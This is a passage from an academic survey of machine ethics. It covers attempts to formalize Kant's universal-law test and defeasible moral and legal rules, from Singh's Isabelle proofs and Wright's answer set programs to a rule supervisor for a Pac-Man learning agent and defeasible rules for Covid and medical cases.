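2. promise, most borrowers lie ⇒ ¬believed

Rule 2 is superior to rule 1. In words: people normally believe promises to repay, but not when most borrowers are liars.

After Lou's lie, only rule 1 applies. Jan believes Karli, and nothing prevents Karli's honest promise from getting her the money. If Karli makes a false promise instead, Jan still believes her and the lie works. But when Karli imagines everyone who wants money lying to get it, rule 2 applies, Jan no longer believes her, and the lie stops working. The false promise therefore fails the test, while the honest one passes. One can also add a rule that people do not believe Lou, which would not affect whether they believe anyone else.

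Fact 1 needs changing too. It provides only one other person who wants travel money, so the universal law guarantees only one other liar. That was enough when a single lie destroyed all trust, but rule 2 applies only if most borrowers lie, so Karli needs to know that many borrowers want money for the same purpose as she does.

Olson, citing Powers, concedes that promising survives occasional defeats and that the ordinary quantifiers "every" and "some" cannot express this. Olson proposes adding quantifiers such as "few" and "most" in future work.

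"Most" would be enough to save the honest promise. If people believed promises only when most borrowers were honest, Lou's lie would no longer lead to a contradiction, and the test requires nothing more. But "most" cannot replace the first default, because Karli needs to conclude that Jan will believe her promise if she is going to book a ticket. That conclusion doesn't follow from the fact that people believe most promises, just as "Tweety flies" doesn't follow from "most birds fly."

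### Other formalizations

Singh avoids Olson's problem with a weaker premise about trust, that nobody believes a falsehood if everyone utters it. Under this premise, one liar does no damage, but even if every borrower in a country lies, they do no damage as long as a single person stays honest. The premise still works in Singh's proof because the circumstances in a maxim, such as being short of money, are true or false of a whole world rather than of particular people, so everyone lies when they hold.

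Singh defines a maxim as a combination of circumstances, an act and a goal. Including the goal lets Singh distinguish lies from jokes. Both involve knowingly saying something false, but only a lie has to be believed to succeed. From the same premise about trust, Singh proves that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible.

Singh wrote all this in Isabelle, a program that finds and checks proofs, on top of a logic of conditional obligation. Using Isabelle, Singh also found a problem that she had not seen in the philosophical literature. The Formula of Universal Law is inconsistent if it applies to maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast", so Singh had to exclude such maxims.

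Powers argued that a Kantian machine would require nonmonotonic logic. Singh answers that conditional obligations can already lapse when the context changes. They can, but Isabelle's own reasoning is monotonic, so any exception to the premise about trust has to be written into that premise from the start.

Singh wrote eight tests to check the system. They require, for example, that obligations never contradict each other and that the system can prohibit natural acts such as killing. The underlying logic alone passed none of the tests, a formalization that Moshe Kroy published in 1976 passed two, and Singh's passed all eight. Because Singh used the tests while developing the system, the perfect score shows that it does what its designer intended, but is weaker evidence about cases that nobody had in mind.

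Bentzen and Lindner formalize a different version of the categorical imperative, which forbids treating anyone as a means without also treating her as an end. Their program takes as input an action's consequences, which of them are goals, and whom each one benefits or harms. You treat someone as an end if at least one of your goals benefits her and none of them harms her. In their version of the false promise, Bob borrows a hundred dollars from Alice with the goal of keeping it forever. He uses Alice to get the money, and his goal harms her, so the action is impermissible. The proof uses no premise about trust, so it holds whether or not other people lie.

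The program's test is extremely demanding. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice thrilled. Everyone benefits, but the test forbids the gift because Alice's happiness is not one of Bob's goals. It also forbids you to take a taxi unless one of your goals is that the driver earns money. But the test is easy to pass by changing the list of goals. If Bob adds "Alice is happy" to his, the flowers become permissible, and the program cannot check whether he really has that goal.

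They also leave the programmer to decide what counts as treating someone as a means. Someone could count as a means only if what happens to them helps to bring about your goal, or whenever your action directly affects them. Suppose you can divert a runaway tram from five people onto a track where it will kill one. Under the first definition you may divert it, because the one person's death does nothing to save the five, but under the second you may not.

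In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) use logic to derive a "test proposition" from an ethical principle and a plan of action, and observation to judge whether the proposition is true. The plan is ethical only if the proposition is true. For Karli, the proposition might be that borrowers could still get money by lying even if everyone who needed money did so. The machine would judge this from data, possibly with machine learning. Kim and colleagues want to keep logic and observation separate because data about how people behave cannot show how they ought to behave.

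This replaces a premise like fact 3 with something the machine can investigate. But nobody has observed a world in which everyone who needs money lies. The machine would have to extrapolate from places where somewhat more or fewer people lie, which is also an assumption, though a better informed one.

### Choosing the maxim

All these tests depend on how someone describes the action. Singh gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". Very few people are called John Doe, so even if all of them lied, lenders would keep trusting everyone else, and the lie would still work. Philosophers call this the tailoring objection, because a person can word a maxim so that it passes the test.

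Olson responds by leaving circumstances out of maxims. This blocks the John Doe case, but it also removes circumstances that matter. You may stay at home to rest if your friend has released you from your promise to meet her, but not if you are ignoring the promise. In both cases your maxim is "I will stay at home in order to rest", unless someone includes the difference in the description of the act.

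One can also cheat the test by writing a very specific purpose into the maxim. Suppose Karli wants the money to see a rare orchid in Bhutan. Hardly anyone shares this purpose, so even if everyone who did lied, most borrowers would still be honest. Under the default about trust, Jan would believe her and the maxim would pass. Olson's strict premise is less realistic but prevents this, because under it one lie destroys all trust, whatever its purpose.

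The description of the act causes similar trouble. Olson admits that the logic may permit a murder under the true description "Karli destroys a collection of cells". Some harmless maxims also fail the test. A plan to go to a café at three o'clock to have it to yourself would not work if everyone who wanted an empty café did the same, but going there is not wrong. Singh mentions critics who object that, under the test, a man could not marry a man, because if all men did so there would be no more children. Kantians usually answer that his real maxim is to marry the person he loves, which everyone can act on.

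That answer also suggests a reply to tailoring. A maxim is supposed to be the principle someone really acts on. If John Doe would tell the same lie under any other name, his name is not part of his maxim, and the test should apply to the broader one. With a machine, one could check this by changing the name in its input and seeing whether it still lies. This exposes a broad maxim disguised as a narrow one. But if a programmer has written a rule that applies only to people called John Doe, the machine really does act on the tailored maxim, which passes the universalization test.

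The other reply is to allow only morally relevant circumstances into a maxim. Singh accepts that somebody would first have to say which circumstances are relevant, and hopes that rules of thumb or machine learning could do this. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, argues that people use practical judgment to do it, and that transformer models, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, have a functional equivalent of that judgment. The models could write the maxims, and the Formula of Universal Law could then test them.

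Having a neural network write the maxim and a theorem prover test it is probably the most practical proposal, but it gives up one of the main advantages of using logic, which is that the answers can be explained. Singh criticizes Delphi, a neural network trained on people's moral judgments, because nobody could explain its answers. An early version approved of genocide if it made everyone happy. In the combined system, the proof would be clear, but it would begin only after the network had chosen whether to describe Karli as "destroying cells" or "murdering Jan", and that choice already determines the verdict.

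### Whether a program can be a Kantian agent

Kant wrote for free and rational beings who can do their duty because they see it is their duty. Ryan Tonkens turned this into a dilemma for machine ethics in 2009. If engineers fail to build such a being, their machine only follows its program and is not a Kantian moral agent. If they succeed, they have made a free and rational being to use as a tool, which Kant's ethics forbids.

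Most replies accept that the machine is not a real agent. According to the summary of *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011), the reprint of Powers's article, the central question is whether a machine could exhibit a "simulacrum" of ethical deliberation, and many humans may do no better. Sanwoolu agrees that AI systems have neither free will nor autonomy in Kant's sense, since a system with built-in Kantian duties would have no choice but to follow them. But we can judge whether something does its job properly without treating it as a moral agent. If a sniffer dog misses a packet of drugs, the results may be serious, but nobody thinks the dog has done wrong. Similarly, we could require an AI system to act only on maxims that pass the test, without praising or blaming it.

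Hooker and Kim (2019) take nearly the opposite view in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*. They argue that ethics is an internal constraint on autonomy rather than an external one, so a fully autonomous machine would be ethical. This may be reassuring about how such a machine would behave, but it does not answer the second half of the dilemma, which is how we would be treating the machine.

For a machine that only has to behave well, Sanwoolu's reply seems good enough. A program without free will can work out as well as a person can whether false promises would stop working if everybody made them, since the answer does not depend on who is asking. However, some of the proofs rely on facts about the agent. Olson's proof of a duty to help assumes that anyone who wills anything is alive and that nobody lives without help. If we put a robot in Karli's place, the first premise is false and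 the duty does not follow. One could replace "alive" with "in working order" and point out that robots need repairs, but then the robot's duty to help people would rest on its own need for repairs. It would be simpler to have the robot test each maxim as if a human being were going to act on it.

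## Kant on conflicting duties and lying

Kant could have accepted a default about when lenders believe borrowers, because it only describes how people behave. Defaults about duties are harder to reconcile with his ethics, because logics of exceptions are meant for duties that can conflict, and Kant denied that duties ever do.

In the introduction to *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant writes that a collision of duties "is not even conceivable" (6:224 in the standard Academy edition). He argues that a duty makes an action practically necessary, and that two opposed rules cannot both be necessary at the same time. If it is your duty to follow one of them, following the other is contrary to your duty. Wright cites the passage as 7:224, presumably by mistake, since her other references to the book are to volume 6.

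Kant then allows that grounds of obligation can collide. You may have two such grounds, one of which is not enough to oblige you. He says expressly that the stronger ground prevails, not the stronger obligation. At the canal, then, your only duty is to save the child. Your promise is a ground for going to the café, but it is the weaker ground, so it gives you no duty to go.

### Grounds as defaults

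Standard deontic logic also rules out conflicting duties, but it cannot represent a ground of obligation that does not produce a duty. Horty's default logic can, if we read triggered defaults as grounds, their ranking as the grounds' relative strength, and the conclusions in the extension as duties.

Timmermann (2013), in *Kantian Dilemmas?*, gives this reading some support. He finds no room in Kant for genuine dilemmas, only for conflicts between defeasible grounds. An agent who recognizes a losing ground makes no mistake, because a valid argument supports it and she correctly judges that the argument applies to her situation. Timmermann thinks this can explain why something remains of the losing side and why a kind of regret makes sense. In Horty's logic, a defeated default also remains a reason, which is why you owe your friend an explanation.

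Horty leaves open the choice between his skeptical and credulous accounts, but a Kantian would need the skeptical one, because on the credulous one your duties to the identical twins conflict. Kant also doesn't say in his remark how to rank the grounds. Timmermann says it is difficult to determine in theory what makes some of them stronger, so here too somebody has to supply the ranking.

A more serious limitation is that, according to Timmermann, grounds conflict only in ethics. Kant distinguishes ethical duties from duties of right, which other people may force you to perform. Wright (2018), in *Rightful Machines*, agrees that grounds do not conflict in law, because a legal duty concerns only outward behaviour. Repaying a debt fulfils your legal duty whether you do it out of honesty or fear of a lawsuit.

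This argument seems to use "ground" in two senses. Your motive for repaying the debt is legally irrelevant, but the loan is not, because it is why you owe the money. Still, if Wright and Timmermann are right about Kant, reading defaults as grounds works for promises to friends but not for statutes, where Wright wants to apply nonmonotonic logic.

### Consistency as a demand on the law

For statutes, Wright instead reads Kant's claim that legal duties never conflict as a demand that the laws a state enforces must be consistent. The claim is false as a description of actual legal systems. Suppose one traffic law requires drivers to stop at stop signs, another forbids them to stop in front of military bases, and a local agency puts up a stop sign in front of a base. Nobody intended the conflict, but a driver who reaches the sign cannot obey both laws.

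The demand comes from Kant's view of why we need a state. People are equals, and each has a right to do what seems right to her. When they disagree about their rights, none of them may impose her answer on the others, even if they all mean well. Only a public authority may settle the matter, under laws everyone could consent to. Wright's (2022) chapter *Rightful Machines*, which shares its title with the earlier thesis, argues that nobody could consent to the enforcement of contradictory duties, because that would mean consenting to arbitrary coercion.

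Kant may not have meant this. He calls a collision of duties inconceivable, which is stronger than saying that legislators should avoid one, and his introduction covers ethical duties as well as legal ones. One could also take him literally and say that the driver faces two conflicting laws but has at most one duty. Wright considers this answer and replies that saying the driver has only one true obligation is already a normative claim. For a logician the difference is small, since on either interpretation the rules may conflict but the duties derived from them must not.

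Wright concludes that a machine should derive every consistent way of resolving a conflict and then adopt exactly one. She calls this credulous reasoning, but it is stricter than the usual kind, which can accept contradictory conclusions from different extensions.

### The killer who is a minor

Wright tests the idea on a case from the legal philosopher Carlos Alchourrón. One statute requires courts to punish anyone who intentionally kills a person, another forbids them to punish minors, and a minor has intentionally killed someone. A skeptical reasoner can conclude only that the killer is a minor. This does not help the court, which must either punish her or let her go.

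Wright writes the case in answer set programming, a form of logic programming that computes the consistent sets of conclusions supported by rules with exceptions. A typical rule is

```
punish :- killer, not -punish.
```

The conclusion comes first, and the conditions follow the sign `:-`. Here `punish` means that the court ought to punish her, and `-punish` means that it ought not to. The word `not` is weaker than the minus sign, because `not -punish` means only that you have not derived `-punish`. The rule therefore works like Reiter's default "killer : punish / punish".

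An answer set corresponds to an extension, and you test for one in much the same way. You first guess a consistent set of conclusions. You then delete every rule that has `not x` among its conditions for some `x` in your guess, and delete the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules. Your guess is an answer set if it contains exactly the conclusions you can derive from the rules that are left.

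Writing the two statutes in the obvious way, as "punish killers unless they are minors" and "do not punish minors unless they are killers", gives no verdict on a killer who is a minor. Such a person is an exception to both rules, so the only answer set contains just the facts. If we write both statutes as normal defaults, we get two answer sets, one for each verdict.

However, neither answer set records which statute gave way, and Wright thinks that Kant's demand requires the law to be precise about this. Her final version adds a sentence for each rule, stating that somebody has to qualify it:

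```
killer. minor. act.
punish :- killer, not qualified1.
qualified1 :- act, not punish.
-punish :- minor, not qualified2.
qualified2 :- act, not -punish.
```

The first line gives the facts, where `act` just means that someone has done something for the court to judge. There are now three answer sets:

| Rule that gives way | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Punish killers | The court ought not to punish her |
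| Do not punish minors | The court ought to punish her |
| Both | None |

To check the first, we guess the facts together with `qualified1` and `-punish`. We delete the rule for `punish`, because it contains `not qualified1`, and the rule for `qualified2`, because it contains `not -punish`. The two remaining rules give `qualified1` and `-punish`, as guessed.

The third answer set is consistent but decides nothing. Wright removes it by requiring a ruling:

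```
:- not ruling.
ruling :- punish.
ruling :- -punish.
```

A rule with no conclusion is a constraint, which excludes any answer set that meets its conditions. This leaves the two answer sets that contain a verdict.

The constraint is needed even when there is no conflict. If the killer is an adult, the program without the constraint still has an answer set in which the rule about killers is set aside for no reason. Adding the constraint leaves only the answer set in which the court ought to punish him.

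But the more general version of the constraint, which Wright uses for other cases, is too weak, because a ruling on any one act satisfies it. Suppose a man murders two people and has no defence for either killing. One answer set then forbids the first killing and qualifies the rule for the second. The constraint has to require a separate ruling on each act to exclude that answer set.

The program doesn't choose between the two verdicts. Wright leaves that to a legitimate public authority, such as a court or a legislature. If a court rules that minors are exempt, the programmer can add

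```
qualified1 :- minor.
```

and only one answer set remains. Wright does the same for self-defence, where the common law settled long ago that the permission to use force limits the rule against murder. In both cases the rule keeps its general escape clause, so that a later court can add further exceptions.

### Leaving the choice to public authority

This is a sensible division of labour for a judge, who does not rely on the program to choose between verdicts. The program shows which verdicts are consistent, which statute each would limit, and what else would follow. For example, if punishment always means prison, only one of the two answer sets sends the minor to prison. The program gives no reason to prefer either verdict.

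A machine that has to act may not have time to consult a judge. In the thesis, Wright imagines a self-driving car that cannot brake in time to avoid five people illegally crossing a motorway. It can swerve, but that would kill a motorcyclist in the next lane. In a state where manufacturers pay for deaths regardless of fault, they will program the car to swerve, because one death costs them less than five. In a state where victims who were at fault cannot recover damages, manufacturers will program it to carry on and kill the five. Wright holds that either state may rightfully enforce its rule.

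Many people would find the second result hard to accept, but the law at least gives an answer. It is less clear what the car should do when no law settles the question. Wright says that unless a law grants you discretion, you have no right to decide on your own whether to kill one person or five. Yet the car has to do something, and Wright's later proposal requires it to adopt exactly one answer set. The thesis suggests that an ethical system might play a role when the law is unresolved, and the 2022 chapter mentions a fallback of violating as few rights as possible. Both suggestions bring back the ethical judgments that public authority was supposed to replace, in the cases where people are most likely to disagree about them.

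A legislature could avoid some of this by passing a rule in advance for unresolved conflicts. Without one, two cars might adopt different answer sets in identical situations, or the same car might do so on different days. People would then not be living under consistent laws, even though each decision was consistent on its own.

Public authority also doesn't cover every moral conflict. Wright gives priority to duties settled by law over ethical ones, and uses this to explain why you may not push a large man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. He has a legal right not to be killed, while your duty to save the five is only ethical. But the law enforces a promise only if it counts as a contract, and a promise to meet a friend for coffee doesn't. If the law doesn't require you to rescue strangers either, the canal case is a conflict between two ethical duties, and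 giving priority to the law doesn't resolve it.

Finally, somebody has to decide whether the authority is legitimate. As Wright presents Kant's view, an unwise or even unjust law may still bind us, but a law that violates fundamental rights of freedom, independence or equality does not. Wright's program takes the laws as given, so it cannot distinguish a bad law that binds from one that has no authority.

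### Rewriting the law instead

Before proposing this program, Wright had reservations about nonmonotonic logic. Alchourrón had rejected it for law because he thought it obscures the difference between describing the law and prescribing. Wright thought the best approach might be the theory of belief revision that Alchourrón published with Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson in 1985, known as AGM after their initials. It defines operations for adding a sentence to a system, removing one, and adding one while restoring consistency.

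For the minor, this means changing the statute. "Punish killers" becomes "punish killers who are not minors", which removes the conflict from the law itself. In a defeasible logic, both statutes can stay as they were, and a separate ranking prevents a contradiction. Wright reports that the two approaches are formally equivalent if one adds a further operation of Alchourrón's to AGM. They therefore differ less in which verdicts follow than in whether citizens can read the exceptions in the law.

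That is a good reason to write down each exception once a court has recognized it, and the program with tracked qualifications allows this. AGM's further goal of a complete statement of every legal rule is less realistic, for the same reason that a complete rule about promises is. The escape clause in Wright's rules leaves room for exceptions that come up later.

### The murderer at the door

Kant's best-known refusal to make an exception concerns lying. A murderer comes to your door and asks where to find a friend you are hiding. The French writer Benjamin Constant argued that you may lie, because "no one has a right to a truth that harms others". Kant replied in "On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy" that reason commands us unconditionally to be truthful in all our declarations.

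This is surprising because Kant thought that the stronger ground prevails, and your friend's life looks like a very strong ground for lying. Wright explains it by arguing that most readers have misunderstood the essay, and that Kant is discussing a legal duty not to lie in official proceedings, such as when testifying in court. Courts could not function if witnesses were free to lie for good causes, so ethical grounds do not count against this duty.

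Wright encodes this version of the dispute as a program with three rules about a witness who could prevent harm by lying: she must tell the truth, she may lie, and she must lie. If all three rules are defeasible, the program has three answer sets, one for each verdict. If the first rule has no exceptions, which is how Kant would probably have written it, the only answer set is the one in which she must tell the truth.

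This makes Kant's position easier to defend, but it doesn't answer Constant. He wanted to know what you may say to the murderer at your door, rather than in a courtroom. Wright accepts that Kant does not directly address that question.

In *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, Ganascia (2007) follows the usual interpretation that Kant forbids lying to the murderer at the door. He moves the scene to occupied France, where the Gestapo or the French militia are looking for your friend, and writes answer set programs to model the ethics of Aristotle, Kant and Constant.

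The program for Aristotle compares the worst consequences of the available actions and selects the least unjust. Lying and murder each count as worse than any other action unless the program lists an exception. With no exceptions listed, each is worse than the other, so you tell the truth in half of the answer sets and lie in the other half. If we add that a lie is better than a murder, only the answer sets in which you lie remain, but Ganascia points out that nothing in the system justifies this addition.

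The program for Kant contains no such comparisons. If you adopt a maxim of answering with a lie, a rule gives everyone else the same maxim. You trust a person unless her maxim is to lie, and in an ideal world you can trust at least one person. Universal lying violates this condition, so you must tell the truth, and your friend dies. (As printed, the condition contains a stray "not", and the program would require you to lie.)

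Because trust is a separate default for each person, one liar loses only his own credibility. This avoids the problem with Olson's premise, under which a single false promise makes all promises useless. But the maxim in Ganascia's program doesn't mention murderers. If everyone lied only to murderers looking for their victims, other people could still trust the answers they get. As with Kant's other examples, the verdict depends on how one describes the maxim.

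In the program for Constant, you tell people the truth unless they do not deserve it. Someone does not deserve the truth if the worst consequence of telling them is worse than a lie. You now lie in every answer set, and Ganascia observes that nobody had to state that lying is better than betraying a friend.

The program still favours the lie, but because of the form of the rule. Murder and lying are each worse than the other, as before. Constant's rule checks only whether murder is worse than lying, which it is, and not whether lying is worse than murder. If we reversed the rule, so that you lie unless lying is worse than what the truth would lead to, you would have to give your friend away under the same values.

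Wright objects that Constant's principle might also permit you to tell the murderer the truth, while the program allows only the lie. This seems right. If the murderer has no right to the truth, you have no duty to tell him, but it doesn't follow that you have a duty to lie. To require the lie, we need a further rule about protecting your friend. Refusing to answer might also protect him, but the program requires you to answer.

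Ganascia also suggests requiring that any system of moral rules always lead to at least one decision. One way to guarantee this is local stratification, which prohibits a conclusion from depending, directly or through other rules, on the failure to derive that same conclusion. This would exclude the rules for the three strangers at the canal, which had no extension. But it would also exclude the two statutes about the minor when we write them as normal defaults, because each applies only if the other does not, so we could not state the conflict that Wright wants a court to resolve.

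Formalizing the dispute shows where Kant and Constant disagree. Kant allows no exceptions to the rule about truthfulness, while Constant allows one that depends on who is listening and what he will do. The programs also reveal assumptions that are easy to miss in prose, such as what the speaker's maxim is and whether the speaker could say nothing. But Wright complains that the answer sets for Aristotle and Kant merely reflect choices that Ganascia made while writing the programs. The same is true of Wright's own strict rule about testimony, which produces Kant's verdict because it leaves out the kind of exception that Kant and Constant were arguing about.

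## Defeasible moral rules in working systems

Ganascia's and Wright's programs each analyse a dispute, and no machine acts on their conclusions. Other researchers have connected defeasible rules to programs that choose actions or advise people on what to do.

The main engineering advantage of defeasible rules is that they are easier to maintain. Hospitals and road authorities often change their rules, and with defeasible rules you can usually add an exception without rewriting the rules it affects. A proof also lists the rules used to reach a verdict, so if you dislike the verdict, you can find which rule to change. Inference in some versions of defeasible logic takes linear time, so a machine can check each action just before carrying it out.

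The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually learns which ones bring the most reward in the long run. You can add penalties for wrongdoing, but Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, point out that it is then hard to explain what the program has learned, and that you have to retrain it whenever a norm changes. They combined the two approaches, giving a trained program a set of defeasible rules that can override its choices.

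### Pac-Man and the ghosts

Neufeld and colleagues' program plays Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze eating food pellets, which earn 10 points each, while two ghosts wander at random. If a ghost catches Pac-Man, the program loses the game. But after Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and it can eat them for 200 points each. Neufeld and colleagues forbid eating ghosts and call the result vegan Pac-Man. Eating ghosts stands in for wrongdoing, and the ban is a useful test because the program could earn points by breaking it.

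Before each move, a separate program called the normative supervisor steps in:

1. It receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, which ghosts are scared, and which of the five moves (north, south, east, west and stop) are possible. It turns these into facts.
2. It adds the rules. The only moral rule is ⇒ O(¬eat). Other rules define what counts as eating a ghost, such as "scared, ghost in range to the north, O(¬eat) ⇒ O(¬north)". Since nobody knows where the ghosts will go next, these rules forbid any move that might end in eating one.
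3. A theorem prover works out which moves the rules forbid, and the supervisor removes them.
4. The trained program chooses the move that it expects to earn the most from those that remain.
5. If the rules forbid every move, the supervisor scores each one by the number of rules it applies minus the number it defeats. It passes on the moves with the highest score and saves a report of the situation.

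The theory rarely contained more than 50 rules, and the prover took about a thousandth of a second per move on an ordinary laptop.

Neufeld and colleagues trained the program on 250 games and tested each set of rules on 1,000. The results below are for a version that had learned to hunt scared ghosts, with totals worked out from the averages per game:

| Rules in force | Games won | Blue ghosts eaten | Orange ghosts eaten |
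|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 870 | 870 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 23 | 20 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 0 | 790 |
| Eat no ghosts or power pellets | 13.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid the areas around power pellets | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The ban on eating ghosts reduced the number eaten from about 1,740 to 43 and hardly affected how often the program won. In nearly all the violations the supervisor recorded, Pac-Man was caught between two scared ghosts, and even standing still might have meant eating one. The same researchers had reported full compliance with this ban in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), but after only 100 games and with a less experienced program.

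Training alone can prevent about as many violations as the supervisor does. An earlier vegan Pac-Man that learned from rewards ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game over 100 games. With the supervisor, the figure was 0.043 for the program that hunted ghosts and 0.02 for one that had learned to avoid them. But the supervisor lets you change the rules without retraining the program. The researchers let Pac-Man eat orange ghosts by deleting one rule.

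These experiments barely use defeasible logic, though. All the norms in the table are prohibitions, so they never conflict and don't need ranking. A list of forbidden moves would have given the same results.

### Revising the rules

The supervisor's reports are meant to help people improve the rules. In a pilot test of 100 games, the version that was allowed to eat only orange ghosts still ate one blue ghost. The researchers found from the records that if Pac-Man and a ghost reach a power pellet together, the ghost becomes scared only after the supervisor has approved the move. They added a rule to keep Pac-Man away from power pellets when a ghost is near, and in the next 100 games it ate no blue ghosts. This is weak evidence that the rule worked, because even if Pac-Man still ate a blue ghost in one game out of a hundred, a run of 100 games without one would happen more than a third of the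 time. In the longer test with a better trained program, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts even without the new rule.

New rules can also make a program play much worse. Pac-Man doesn't need power pellets to win, but when the rules forbade them, it won only 13.9% of its games. The program was trained without the ban, so it may keep trying to move toward a power pellet. When the supervisor removes that move, the program's second choice may be to stand still, and Pac-Man then stays in place until the ghosts' positions change or one of them catches it.

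Two further versions do test exceptions. In the first, once Pac-Man has eaten a ghost, a defeater lifts the ban for the rest of the game. In 1,000 games, Pac-Man broke the ban 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. In the second, the defeater lifts the ban only for ghosts of the colour Pac-Man has already eaten. Pac-Man broke the ban 57 times and ate 68 ghosts.

Both versions broke the ban more often than the version with no exceptions, which ate only 43 ghosts in all. Neufeld and colleagues think the permission affected what the program learned. The program still earned points for ghosts it ate with permission, so it got into more situations where it couldn't avoid eating one. The logic derived the permission correctly, but whoever wrote the permission had not considered its effect on a program that learns from rewards.

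The researchers also added a contrary-to-duty rule modelled on Forrester's gentle murder: if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. They tested it on one recorded situation in which every move was forbidden. With the new rule, the supervisor recommended only standing still, because moving would have broken both rules.

This method of choosing the lesser evil does not account for how serious each rule is. Breaking one grave rule scores better than breaking two trivial ones, and splitting a rule in two doubles its influence. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes a supervisor for the same game that uses answer set programming, so the design does not depend on this particular logic.

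### Using the rules in training

A supervisor that only rules out moves cannot plan ahead. Neufeld compares it to a system that alerts a self-driving car to a private road only when the car reaches it, so the car has to turn back even though it could have taken another route from the start.

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, therefore also used the logic during training. The program receives a penalty whenever it makes a move that the rules forbid. It learns to predict penalties and points separately, and considers both when choosing a move. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which strategies minimize violations. Someone still has to decide how to weigh penalties against points, or give penalties strict priority.

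The test used a much smaller maze with one ghost. After 9,000 training games, the results over 1,000 games were:

| Use of the logic | Games won | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 851 |
| Supervisor only | 46.6% | 0 |
| Penalties in training only | 82.0% | 142 |
| Both | 86.3% | 1 |

The supervisor alone prevented every violation, but the program had learned to rely on eating the ghost and played badly when it couldn't. With penalties alone, the program learned to win more often but still ate the ghost in about one game out of seven. Combining the two worked best, and the program ate only one ghost, again by accident at the power pellet.

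Giving penalties strict priority made the program useless in the larger maze. It stayed where it started because it could not break any rules there.

Penalties also raise a problem that the supervisor does not. If you break the speed limit to get your dying child to hospital, the duty to your child overrides the limit and the logic imposes no penalty, which seems right. But it also imposes no penalty if you carelessly promise to be in two places at once and then keep the more important promise. Neufeld suggests that a machine should sometimes be penalized in such cases so that it learns to avoid causing conflicts. The method also treats all forbidden actions alike, so once you have missed an appointment through laziness, it gives you no reason to apologize.

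In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) counts the violations each action involves, so a missed appointment with an apology is penalized less than one without. The paper also describes how to work out the verdicts in advance, so the theorem prover need not run at every step. This matters because Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the efficient use of defeasible deontic logics in learning programs an open problem.

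In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) modify a technique from safe reinforcement learning so that the program minimizes penalties for violations rather than maximizing rewards for compliance. They report that their version handles exceptions, contrary-to-duty obligations and deadlines in case studies. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) is a more recent example of work on such programs.

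### Vaccines and a patient who refuses treatment

Horty suggested treating ordinary "ought" statements as defeasible. Dennis and Perea del Olmo take up this idea in *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, a paper for a 2021 workshop on computational machine ethics. They use defeasible logic rather than Horty's default logic because it is easy to translate into the programming language Prolog.

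Their first example is a simplified set of Covid-19 rules. Everyone ought to get vaccinated and wear a face mask, unless they have a medical reason not to. People who are not vaccinated ought not to go to work or to the pub, but a defeater lifts the ban on work for key workers. Neither Ms C. nor Ms L. is vaccinated. Ms C. is a key worker and has a medical reason not to be vaccinated. The program concludes that both women ought to wear masks and stay away from the pub, and that Ms L. also ought to get vaccinated and stay away from work. It also gives the rules that led to each conclusion.

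Dennis and Perea del Olmo argue that keeping exceptions separate makes the rules easier for the people affected to understand, and easier to revise when the situation changes quickly. The example supports this, and the separation also lets Ms C. see which rule keeps her out of the pub even though she can't safely have the vaccine. If she thinks this is unfair, she knows which exception to ask for, but the program cannot determine whether she deserves it.

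In the second example, Mrs A. is 88 and has severe anaemia, possibly from bleeding in her stomach, which could kill her. She refuses to be examined or treated. Dennis and Perea del Olmo give the program three versions of the case:

| What Mrs A. has done | What the doctor ought to do |
|---|---|
| Expressed no refusal | Obtain consent, examine her, treat her and consult her next of kin |
| Refused treatment | The same |
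| Refused treatment in a living will | Nothing |

In the second version, the program recommends treating a woman who has said no. This is because one rule implies that people with anaemia are not in their right mind, and another that such people cannot refuse consent. The medical basis for the first rule is only that anaemia *can* affect judgment. As a default, it implies that Mrs A. is incompetent unless she has a living will. A doctor would presumably talk to her and find out. (The definitions in the paper actually imply that her refusal should block the treatment, because it counts as a fact and the defeater it triggers outranks the rule about treating her. Even then, the program would still presume that she was not in her right mind.)

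The program also does not specify that the doctor should obtain consent before the examination, or that the examination depends on consent. Dennis and Perea del Olmo could have added times to the rules, but thought this might make the rules harder to follow.

They also want the program to reason from ends to means. If a government ought to make international travel possible, and vaccine passports would do so, the program should be able to infer that the government ought to introduce them. They suggest a rule that if X leads to Y and you ought to bring about Y, you ought to do X. This rule is far too strong unless other rules can defeat it. For example, you ought to save the child in the canal, and draining the canal would save the child, but it doesn't follow that you ought to drain the canal.

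Two examples are too few to give an error rate, and it isn't obvious what would count as an error. The program's designers expected the second verdict on Mrs A.

### Letting the latest request win

The systems above all need someone to rank their rules. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* avoids this by letting later statements defeat earlier ones. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus want a machine to keep track of what a person wants as she adds exceptions or changes her mind. If your sister said weeks ago that you shouldn't help her cook, and now asks you to help with the vegetables, you should help.

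The calculus combines this with a form of inheritance. A ban covers more specific acts, so "don't cook vegetables" also rules out cooking peppers. An obligation extends to more general acts, so if you must help cook vegetables, you must help cook. The order of the statements can therefore affect how much of the earlier one survives:

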